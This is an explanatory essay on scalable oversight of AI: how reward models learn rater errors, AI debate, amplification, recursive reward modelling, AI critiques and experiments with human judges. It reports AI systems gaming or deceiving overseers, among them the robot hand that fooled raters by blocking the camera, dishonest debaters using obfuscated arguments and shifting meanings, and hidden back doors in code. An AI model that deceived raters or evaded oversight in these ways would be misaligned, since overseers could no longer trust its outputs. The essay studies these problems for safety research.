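Random errors do much less harm than predictable ones. A neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. A predictable error makes a wrong label the most common one for some kind of case, so the network learns that label.

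A rough calculation shows that a reward model has more reason to learn raters' errors when a short rule describes them. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers and choose correctly in 95 percent of them. In the other 5 percent they always choose wrongly, and these pairs share a feature, such as a wrong answer with a long list of references. A reward model that tracked the truth and treated the errors as random would need about 0.29 extra bits of information per pair to reproduce the raters' choices, or nearly 2,900 bits in all. A model that learned the rule behind the errors would need only enough extra bits to state the rule. At 8 bits per character, this takes fewer bits if the rule is shorter than about 350 characters. With only 100 pairs, the truth-tracking model would need just 29 extra bits, which is too few to state any useful rule, so it would be the simplest model of the ratings.

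Real networks tend to learn simple regularities in their data, though they don't literally search for its shortest description. To the extent that they learn such regularities, collecting more judgements from the same raters makes a reward model better at predicting ratings but worse at tracking the truth. Rater errors that follow no simple rule act more like noise and do less damage.

The same reasoning covers truths that people predictably reject, such as the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem. A system that learns to give the popular wrong answer need not become worse at probability. Yudkowsky points out that when a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the reward in training and goes wrong elsewhere. A system's knowledge can therefore keep improving while it still gives the answers raters like.

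Systems exploited raters in this way long before they were very capable. In 2017 OpenAI used human approval to train a system to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The system learned to place the hand between the ball and the camera, so that it would look to a person watching as if the hand had grasped the ball.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is much stronger than this evidence supports. He argues that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings people give would kill those people, because with enough power the surest way to get high ratings is to deceive the raters or take control of the ratings. Actual training is far from perfect maximisation. Language models get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, and a penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much training by approval then changes them. When OpenAI trained models to summarise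 text in 2020, human raters found that a little of this training improved the summaries and too much made them worse, although the reward model's scores kept rising. A developer who stops early enough can avoid some of the damage.

Penalising a model for drifting from the original version gives less protection against common misconceptions than against strange behaviour, such as offering a rater a bribe. The original model would hardly ever offer a bribe, but it has already learned common misconceptions from training on much of the internet, so it needs to drift only slightly to state one. In the first worked example, the system almost entirely stopped giving the correct answer despite the drift penalty.

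### Looking inside the model

Flint accepted Christiano's argument and took it to count against a whole approach to building AI, in which developers define a large space of possible systems, score each one by its behaviour, and search for one with a high score. Flint notes how odd a chopstick factory would look if it worked this way, with one department making sticks of every shape and another returning only a score for each. The approach works where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can design one, but behaviour alone may not distinguish an honest model from one that says whatever is believable. Flint argues that people have to understand how the model works inside to tell the two apart, and that they should rely more on design, as the engineers of aeroplanes and microwave ovens do.

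Christiano agreed that design's record in other fields was a reason for hope, but replied that search was working much better than design in AI. His main hope for design was that AI systems might one day do the designing. Another participant doubted that design would solve the problem even then. If engineers understood every part of an AI system at the start and then let it read a book, it would end up with ideas that nobody had put there, and people would again have to find out what it had learned. Flint answered that design should at least supply the basic architecture, within which the system would still search for explanations and plans.

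This reply leaves the ceiling in place for training that relies on approval alone, but it suggests a way around that limit. With a reliable internal sign of honesty, developers could reward a true answer that no rater found convincing. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get models to report what they know, has a similar aim. But using such a sign in training is risky because, as MIRI warned, training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

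### Questions without a single right answer

Another objection is that a model may not contain the fact that people want from it. One commenter on Flint's essay doubted that a network that predicts the motion of the planets must have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers made predictions without them. Ptolemy used combinations of circles. A network that had learned something similar would have no law of gravity to report, and an honest account of its workings would describe circles. Two networks could even make the same predictions by different methods, and then the question of what "the model" knows about the motion of the planets would have no single answer.

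The same doubt applies to some of Christiano's other examples. He contrasts a company's market price with the real value of its intellectual property, but that value may depend on what the owner plans to do with it. He also contrasts how a group of senators will vote, which is a definite fact, with the state of their alliances, which may have several equally good descriptions. In such cases, a rater who rejects the model's description may not be rejecting a truth.

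The objection rules out these examples but not all others. Some facts do not depend on how anyone describes them, such as whether an intruder has access to a computer or whether a machine part has a crack, though people may be unable to check them during training. Many of the most important safety questions are about facts of this kind, including whether an AI system has inserted a hidden flaw into a program.

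### How low the ceiling lies

Nearly everyone can accept that there is some limit to what approval can teach, since the coin toss that only the two advisers saw is enough to establish one. The practical question is whether the tasks people need AI for lie beyond that limit, which depends on the tasks and on the help raters can get.

Yudkowsky thinks oversight by approval falls far short of what people need. In his view someone must use AI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop every other project from building an AI that destroys the world. If people could not already carry out the act themselves, it would rely on things the AI had worked out and they had not. They could not foresee all its effects, so MIRI's list concludes that if an output is enough for a pivotal act, people cannot check that it is safe before they use it. He adds that an AI whose plans people could understand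 completely would be much weaker than humans in the field those plans cover.

The argument depends on the premise that a pivotal act is necessary. People who expect to make AI safe by more gradual means could use answers far less ambitious than a plan to save the world. The argument also assumes that raters must foresee every effect of a plan, which they cannot do for most human plans either. They may only need to judge plans well enough to choose a good one over a bad one, and many researchers think that judging an answer is easier than producing it. But unlike ordinary planners, an AI may be trying to deceive the people who check its plans, and Yudkowsky considers this the main danger.

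Christiano's position lies between these. In 2020 he thought models would probably build up important inaccessible knowledge in the long run, but he was unsure how bad the problem would become or how early. Patel (2026) summarises his current view in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November. In this view, better graders and fixes for systems that game their rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI. The limit on what raters can recognise then matters a great deal, because people would have to identify a correct solution when an AI system proposed one.

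In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated how hard the problem is with Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. The forum user gustaf transcribed the 90-minute exchange, held at the ILIAD III conference, in *Transcript* (2026). Each was to state beliefs that the other might reject, and they raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky began by saying he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss Resolution's plans and then scalable oversight in depth.

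Their first disagreement was therefore about how hard the whole task is. Someone who accepts that human judges have limits could take either side, depending on how much they expect better methods to achieve within those limits. Experiments have not settled this. Irving has written that most work on scalable oversight has been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and sets of questions built to expose the problem.

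## The view that debate can make almost any truth convincing

A rater who reads a single answer has to find its faults unaided. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a second AI system to find them and having the two systems argue in front of a person. They hoped the person could then correctly judge questions far beyond what anyone could answer or check alone. If they are right, the limit on oversight by approval applies mainly to raters who don't hear an opposing argument, and people could be convinced of most truths.

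### The game and its central claim

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps with instructions to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win as often as possible. Both can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Human judges would not have to read every training debate, because a developer could train a model to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

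Neither debater has to lie. Both may defend the same answer, but experimenters usually assign one a wrong answer to see whether the honest side wins.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the judge picks the truth with probability w when one debater defends it and the other defends the most persuasive falsehood, and that debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. Against a truthful opponent, a debater wins with probability 1/2 by telling the truth and 1 − w by lying. Against a lying opponent, it wins with probability w by telling the truth and 1/2 by lying. If w is above 1/2, telling the truth is the better choice whatever the opponent does.

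*Writeup* sets the same condition: the best strategy is honest if judges prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. In practice, its team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, so that honesty would have a clear advantage.

Like debate, approval training rewards the truth only when it does better than the best falsehood. But in approval training, the rater judges each answer without hearing anyone argue against it. In a debate, the honest side can attack the falsehood before the judge decides, so a truth that would get less approval than the falsehood can still win.

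### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice has no answer, so the judge chooses Bali.

The debaters never mentioned beaches, jet lag or the price of flights. A full case for Bali would cover all of these, along with every reply and every reply to a reply. If debaters could choose from ten statements at each turn, a six-turn debate could go a million different ways, and the judge would read only one of them.

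One line of argument can be enough because each debater picks the strongest statement available. If jet lag had been a better objection than the passport, a skilled Alice would have raised it. When the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her other objections would have failed too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that this inference is only as good as the debaters' ability to predict which lines of argument will win. The inference also requires the debaters to stick to their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won at once, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

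Spectators of board games make the same inference. An amateur who could not find a single good move in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

Debate helps with answers whose justification is too long for a person to check, such as which transit plan is best. The judge compares the proposed plan with only one alternative, the best the opponent can find. If the judge doesn't find the alternative better, the proposed plan is probably the best.

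Irving and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Two programs could see a digit, and the judge, an image classifier, could not. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The classifier was right 59 percent of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 89 percent of the time when the programs chose them. When the lying program did not have to name a digit at the start and could adapt to the other's moves, the honest program won only 74 percent of the time. Naming a digit at the start limits the arguments the lying program can make, so the honest program has fewer to defeat.

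The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. A debate needs to end on some facts that the debaters cannot lie about, and there are none in the example of the coin toss that only two advisers saw.

### What a judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues supported their hopes with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They worked out which questions this judge could settle with different kinds of help.

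| Help the judge gets | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Is this number prime? |
| An answer to check | NP | Can a school schedule its exams without a clash? |
| An answer and one objection | Σ₂P | Does the best transit plan include a tunnel? |
| A long debate | PSPACE | Can White force a win within a set number of moves? |
| A long debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Can a school with too many exams to list schedule them without a clash? |

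Each class contains the ones above it, and most researchers believe that each is larger than the last. Ordinary approval training corresponds to NP, because the rater has to recognise a good answer but not produce it. For example, finding an exam timetable without clashes may take an enormous search, but checking one is easy.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. A long debate can settle any problem in this class because it has the same form as a two-player game. Alice's answer is right if she can open with a statement and then answer whatever Bob says at each turn so that the judge finally says yes, just as White can force a win in chess if White has a winning response to whatever Black plays.

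A single prover can also convince a quick judge of anything in PSPACE, using random questions like those of the colour-blind verifier. But the known proof requires rewriting the judge's procedure as algebra and evaluating it at points that correspond to no real question, which is possible when the judge is a program but not when the judge is a person. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can question but whose workings they cannot inspect. With two competing debaters, the judge can still settle everything in PSPACE under this restriction.

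### Counting primes

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, in front of a judge who can add and can test a single number but has no time to test a hundred. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until a single number remains.

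| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 3 + 2 | 76–88 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 83–88 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 86–88 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 86–87 |
| 86–87 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 87 |

Alice now has to claim that 87 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 29, and Alice loses. If Alice had answered 25 at the start and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

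The advantage grows with the size of the question. For the numbers up to 2^100, or about 10^30, the debate takes a hundred rounds, and the judge checks a hundred sums and tests one number. The fastest method Irving and colleagues knew for computing the count directly would take roughly 2^50 steps, or about 10^15.

A judge can often read even less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect. Suppose that answering a question takes a circuit of about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. It takes 20 bits to pick out one gate in a million, and the judge reads three more for that gate's output and its two inputs. They proved that whenever an efficient debate can settle a problem, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only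 with the logarithm of the question's length.

### Cross-examination

PSPACE leaves out problems that involve something too large to describe within the debate. *Writeup* reports that human debaters ran into a version of this limit when they used ambiguous phrases. In an argument about a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" could include or exclude the air trapped inside the ice, and the dishonest debater switched between the two meanings as convenient. The honest debater could not clarify every such phrase in the few hundred characters available.

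The same trick works with primes. Suppose a liar claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar says three of them are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If challenged on the first count, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5. If challenged on the second, the liar lists 5 and 7.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the liar from earlier in the debate, which does not know where the attack will come. If the copy says "between" excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. If it says "between" includes 5, the two ranges overlap, so adding the counts no longer gives the total. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

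Since the copies of a debater cannot coordinate, the debater has to settle every detail of its argument in advance, including those of an object far too large to write down. This is why cross-examination extends debate to NEXP. For example, the debater could commit to a timetable for more exams than anyone could list, and the opponent could ask separate copies about the few exams that clash.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

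These results assume that the debaters can compute anything. To find the half of a range that Alice has lied about, Bob has to know how many primes it really contains. If Bob had to guess, and Alice kept the lie in one half each time, his chance of following it through a hundred splits would be 1 in 2^100. If he lost track of it, the judge would test a number that Alice had described correctly, and would side with her.

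*Writeup* calls the assumption unrealistic, and its team found that a dishonest debater could use obfuscated arguments to exploit its failure. Li and colleagues have since designed a debate that works for debaters with limited computing power, but only on questions that can be broken into parts so that a small error in one part does not overturn the whole answer.

Present models are far from the ideal. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving said that their accuracy decays after only a few turns of adversarial back-and-forth, and that none of the scalable oversight methods now in use is sure to work at scale. Irving expects a superintelligent system to sustain such an exchange, so experiments on present models may reveal little about how it would debate.

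### Judging words one does not understand

The theory also assumes that the judge handles every statement correctly, and a human judge may not know what the statements mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge cannot follow either of them, so they narrow the dispute until it concerns a single inference:

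1. The free functor is a left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor.

A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the fourth statement follows from the other three. The argument has the same form as this one: the tenant is the owner's spouse, there is only one owner, nobody has more than one spouse, so there is only one tenant. If Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth, the judge can rule for Bob. Alice cannot then move on to another step, because she has already said that this lemma was the first mistake. The judge would be right about the answer without understanding why, much like Erdős after the computer simulation.

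Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. A debater might make a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, and the opponent might miss it. A debate might also run to a hundred statements when the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory three are enough, just as someone can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal, but Irving and colleagues suspected that people would make more mistakes judging this way.

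The inference about functors is also an unusually easy case, because the judge can tell whether it is valid from its form alone. Often a judge needs some idea of what a term means to understand an objection that involves it, and some mathematical concepts take years to learn. Debaters may be able to get around this by telling the judge one simple property of the concept and arguing only from that.

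### The visitor to 1800

Marius Hobbhahn, who invented the example of a time traveller trying to convince someone in 1800 about Fortnite, at first doubted that debate could bridge such a gap. The traveller would have to establish electricity, then computers, then video games and the internet. Rohin Shah replied that a complete justification, built only from things a person in 1800 could check, might contain 2^1000 claims, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the listener has to follow only one path through them. If the opponent denied that electricity exists, the debate might come down to whether two balloons repel each other after someone rubs them on hair. (Rubber balloons came a little later, but rubbed amber would do.)

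Hobbhahn objected that the traveller must prove several things, including that such a game could exist and that the traveller had played it, while the opponent must refute only one. Shah answered that the opponent can attack only one part, so should choose the weakest. An opponent who loses the argument about electricity cannot then question whether the traveller really played. The listener knows only that an opponent determined to win chose not to attack the other parts, and never learns why they are true.

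Hobbhahn then asked whether anyone could teach quantum physics to a dog. Shah agreed that debate would fail with dogs as judges, because they fall below what Shah called the universality threshold. A judge above the threshold could understand any concept given unlimited time and explanation. No real judge has unlimited time, but being above the threshold guarantees that a justification exists. If a person would accept an answer after a billion years of study, the steps of that study form a tree of arguments, and a debate can test that tree by following one path.

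Shah thought it implausible that people are below the threshold. But he and Hobbhahn agreed that debate could go wrong if human physics were fundamentally mistaken and both debaters knew it. One debater could argue from the textbooks, while the other would have to overturn them, and in a short debate the one defending the textbooks would win. Hobbhahn came to think that a longer debate could favour the truth, since the honest debater could begin by pointing out what the textbooks fail to explain and then introduce the new theory gradually.

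Another critic later pressed Shah about a judge who could never grasp what energy is. Shah did not think debate had to cope with such a judge. The plan would be to reach very capable systems in steps, so that the gap between debaters and judge stays fairly small. The critic answered that gaps of this kind already exist between people.

Nobody has shown that the threshold exists or that people are above it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that would correct the mistakes of strong judges and magnify the biases of weak ones. Irving and Askell present a sharp threshold only as an intuition, and they allow that it could differ from question to question, so that even good judges would be too weak for many questions. An obvious reason it might differ is that judges have prior beliefs. The path of a debate can depend on a premise that both debaters accept and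 the judge rejects, and neither debater then has any reason to defend it. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, selecting good ones or training them, but experiments with human judges would have to show whether any of this is enough.

### Admitting ignorance

Even the best possible debate will leave some questions open, because neither debater knows the answer or the argument does not fit within the limit. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters would answer these questions anyway, and that nobody could tell the wrong answers from the right ones. They would therefore tell the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To win, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

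A board game allows a cleaner test. Suppose the debate has room for 100 moves, and Alice claims that the game will go on too long for anyone to settle it in that many. They then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable and Alice's claim fails, but if she is still in the game after 100 moves, her claim was justified.

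In the worked example with strict raters, a system could get a flat reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to any question. Here a debater gets the reward only by defending "I don't know" against an opponent who gains by showing that the question has an answer. The judge still needs the right standard for accepting that response. If the standard is too easy to meet, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would soon notice that, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which a debater confidently answers a question that should have stayed open and the opponent cannot prove that it is open.

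Like the flat payment, this rule doesn't make an unconvincing truth more convincing. Irving and colleagues consider an honest admission of ignorance fine but think a successful lie could be disastrous.

### Reasoning that a judge may never accept

Irving and colleagues raised a further doubt about their own proposal, one that more computing power for the debaters would not remove. Some arguments work only if the judge accepts the method of reasoning they depend on. For example, an argument that combines several uncertain pieces of evidence may require a judge who understands probability. A more capable system might use methods that no human knows. It would first have to convince the judge that they were sound, "which might prove to be impossible".

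The prime-counting debate avoids this difficulty because the total is the sum of the counts for two halves, and the judge already trusts addition. Irving and colleagues did not know whether narrowing a dispute to one consideration gives the right result when considerations combine in more complicated ways.

Debate can run into trouble even when the mathematics is simple. Suppose that Alice and Bob debate the Monty Hall problem, with Alice saying that switching wins two times in three and Bob saying that it makes no difference. Alice lists three equally likely cases, one for each door that might hide the car, and Bob has to concede that switching wins in two of them. They now disagree only about whether counting these cases gives the right probability once the host has opened a door. Vos Savant's critics rejected this step even after seeing her table of outcomes. A debate might have done better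 than her magazine column, because an opponent could have made them say which row they disputed. But if a judge accepts every row and still rejects the total, the debaters have no smaller claim left to argue about.

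## The view that AI assistance can extend what raters can judge

Debate trains two AI systems to win, and a judge decides which of them is right. In recursive evaluation, developers instead train AI systems to help a rater by answering parts of a question or pointing out mistakes in a proposed answer. Raters can train the first helpers on tasks simple enough to judge without help. Supporters hope that each set of helpers will let people judge somewhat harder answers, and so train the next set.

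### Judging an answer and producing one

The hope rests on the premise that judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. Leike (2023) defended this premise with everyday examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while head of alignment at OpenAI. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can choose between phones they could never build. A programmer who would never have found a bug in a large program can quickly confirm it once someone points out the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug.

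Leike granted some exceptions. Encrypting a message is far easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, since they are very hard to forge and anyone can verify them. Leike cared most about whether the premise holds for the tasks people need AI for, and claimed that it does for academic research, including AI alignment research. He was less sure about economic policy, where he doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which policies are good.

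The exceptions matter more when the writer of an answer may be trying to mislead. Judging a program may be easier than writing a good one, but a programmer can hide a back door in an afternoon that a reviewer would need weeks to find. Judging may also be easier than producing an answer and still be too hard. An answer that would take a rater a thousand years to produce and ten years to check fits the premise but is no use for training. Leike's case for AI assistance started from a similar worry, that AI systems can attempt harder tasks every year while the range of tasks that unaided people can reliably judge does not grow with them.

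### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. It works in rounds:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers.
4. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model and a harder question.

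Suppose the model can at first answer only questions that a person could settle in a few minutes, and that each round splits a question into three, so nobody has to combine more than three answers at once. The model can then answer questions with three such parts after one round, nine after two, and 81 after four.

Amplification seems most useful for truths whose justification is too long to read, because nobody has to follow all of it. It helps less with an expert's sense that a project will fail, which may not divide into parts that can be handed out, and not at all with a coin toss that only the model saw.

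OpenAI tried something similar in 2021 on whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the book, so that raters could judge each step without having read the book. Wu and colleagues reported in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that the model matched the quality of human-written summaries for about 5 percent of books. Many of the other summaries read more like lists of events than accounts of a story, and a rater who sees only parts of a book can easily miss how the parts connect.

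### How small errors add up

A long series of easy judgements can fail even if each one is nearly always right. If a true claim depends on all 81 of its parts being true, and raters misjudge each part 1 percent of the time, the chance that they judge every part correctly is 0.99^81, or about 44 percent. Producing the 81 parts by repeated three-way splits takes 40 splits (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). If people also make 1 percent of those splits wrongly, the chance that every step is right falls to 0.99^121, or about 30 percent.

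A developer can nearly remove the problem by having three raters judge each part and following the majority, if the raters make their mistakes independently. The majority is then wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and the chance that all 81 verdicts are correct rises to about 98 percent. If all three raters make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than a single rater.

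| Raters per part | Their mistakes | Chance that all 81 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent of verdicts | 44% |
| 3 | Independent | 98% |
| 3 | Half shared, half independent | 66% |
| 3 | All shared | 44% |

With half of the mistakes shared, even a thousand raters per part would raise the figure only to 67 percent. If the mistakes were independent, five raters per part would be enough even for a much larger task. Four more rounds of splitting would give 6,561 parts, and majorities of five would still get all of them right 94 percent of the time.

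In this example, random mistakes cause true claims to be rejected far more often than they cause false claims to be accepted. With one rater per part, the developer would reject the true claim 56 percent of the time, because a single false alarm is enough to reject it. A claim with one false part would be accepted only if the rater missed the error in that part and no one raised a false alarm about the other 80, which happens less than 0.5 percent of the time. Approval training would still reward the truth, since c (0.44) is far above s (0.0045).

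Mistakes that raters share can reverse this. If one of the 81 parts is a truth that every rater rejects, the whole claim never wins approval, no matter how many raters the developer hires. Splitting a question can help raters accept a truth they would otherwise reject only if they can be convinced of every part.

### Helpers trained on easier judgements

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, helps the rater judge an answer as a whole. Leike used software as an example. People can tell whether a reported bug is real, so a developer can use ordinary RLHF to train a model that finds bugs. Raters then use the bug-finder to judge whole programs that they could not reliably judge alone, and the developer uses their verdicts to train a model to write programs. Some bugs show up only in a complicated test, which may contain a mistake, so the rater may need another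 helper that finds mistakes in tests. The developer can keep adding helpers as long as none of them depends on the judgements it is supposed to support.

The hard part is knowing when to trust a helper. Once helpers do work that people cannot check directly, a fault in one helper's training carries over to every judgement that relies on that helper. Leike also worried that a capable model would understand better than its developers which tasks their current helpers could not handle, and would do whatever it liked on those. He imagined developers sometimes using other helpers to check the helpers' work, but did not know how developers would tell which tasks the helpers could handle.

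Even so, Leike thought one layer of help would achieve a lot. With good critics, raters could identify all the alignment research that has no flaw they would recognise when shown it. He wanted AI systems to do much of this research, because the solutions to some alignment problems may be too complex for people to find in the time they have.

### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

The simplest kind of help for a rater is a written critique of an answer's flaws. Saunders and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Raters looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, by people, and by people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. They found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read a model's critiques, roughly 50 percent more in the main comparison. Leike, who worked on the study, described the effect as still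 fairly subtle.

Deliberate flaws are useful because the experimenters know what the raters ought to find. Leike recommended a general version of the method, in which someone damages a real answer and each rater sees either the original or the damaged version, with or without help. A listener objected that people or their helpers might learn to detect signs of the tampering. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, since an assistant might recognise the typical output of a model told to insert a mistake. Raters could then do well on such answers and still miss mistakes that arise naturally.

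Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to tell good summaries from bad ones with their ability to explain what was wrong. They concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they cannot or do not put into words, so the models' critiques would not help a rater find those flaws.

Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

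A critique that reports an imaginary bug can make a rater reject correct code, which means critiques can lower c as well as s. A critique of the critique can prevent this. If a critic objects that a function fails when it receives an empty list, a second helper can show that the program never passes it one, and the rater then only has to check that reply. Each added layer brings the procedure closer to debate.

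Critiques can also allow raters to approve an unfamiliar truth without being convinced of it. On the hard questions in the earlier example, raters approved the truth 20 percent of the time and the best falsehood 60 percent. Suppose they are instead told to approve every answer unless a critique convinces them that it is wrong. If a misleading critique of the truth succeeds 30 percent of the time and a sound critique of the falsehood succeeds 70 percent of the time, c rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and s falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This works less well against a firm prior belief. A rater who is sure that an answer is wrong will readily accept a bad argument against it, and if misleading critiques of the truth succeed 80 percent of the time, c is back at 0.2.

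### What people gain from an AI assistant

Experiments on whether AI assistance makes people better judges need questions that the participants cannot answer but experts can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this called "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts, who mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from both medical research and a great deal of health misinformation.

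Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. Five participants answered 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from school to professional level. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Participants could chat freely with an AI assistant. With its help they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided, so the results come from only eight people.

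Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found that participants did better on the exam questions the less they talked to the assistant. They sent 4.5 messages on average when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest.

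This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone weighing an argument. Imagine a person who knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, and a model that is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone gets about 55 right and the model 70. Together they get 82, because the person corrects the model on the 12 questions that it gets wrong and the person knows. Once models get those 12 right too, the person adds nothing. Recchia and colleagues did not find the same pattern for the stories, where participants could hardly have known the answers beforehand, so the strategy probably does not explain the gain there.

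Their own experiments found no gain. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, but people who used it were right only 69 percent. Those who also read a model-written argument for each option reached 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment involved 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that its answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with this guidance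 were right 73 percent of the time, and people without it 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its answers.

The research usually made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and concluded that it must be right. The guidance gave them limited help in finding a contradiction. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 percent of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the correct answer.

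The guidance may also have done some harm. People with guidance moved toward GPT-4's answer less than people without it when the answer was right, but just as much when it was wrong. The effect was modest and came from an exploratory analysis, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help. They also knew of no published experiment in which a method of scalable oversight had made human judges more accurate than showing them a leading model's own answer.

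### Whether models can judge research

To help people judge alignment research, AI systems have to judge it well themselves. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Four researchers individually scored proposals written by a model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

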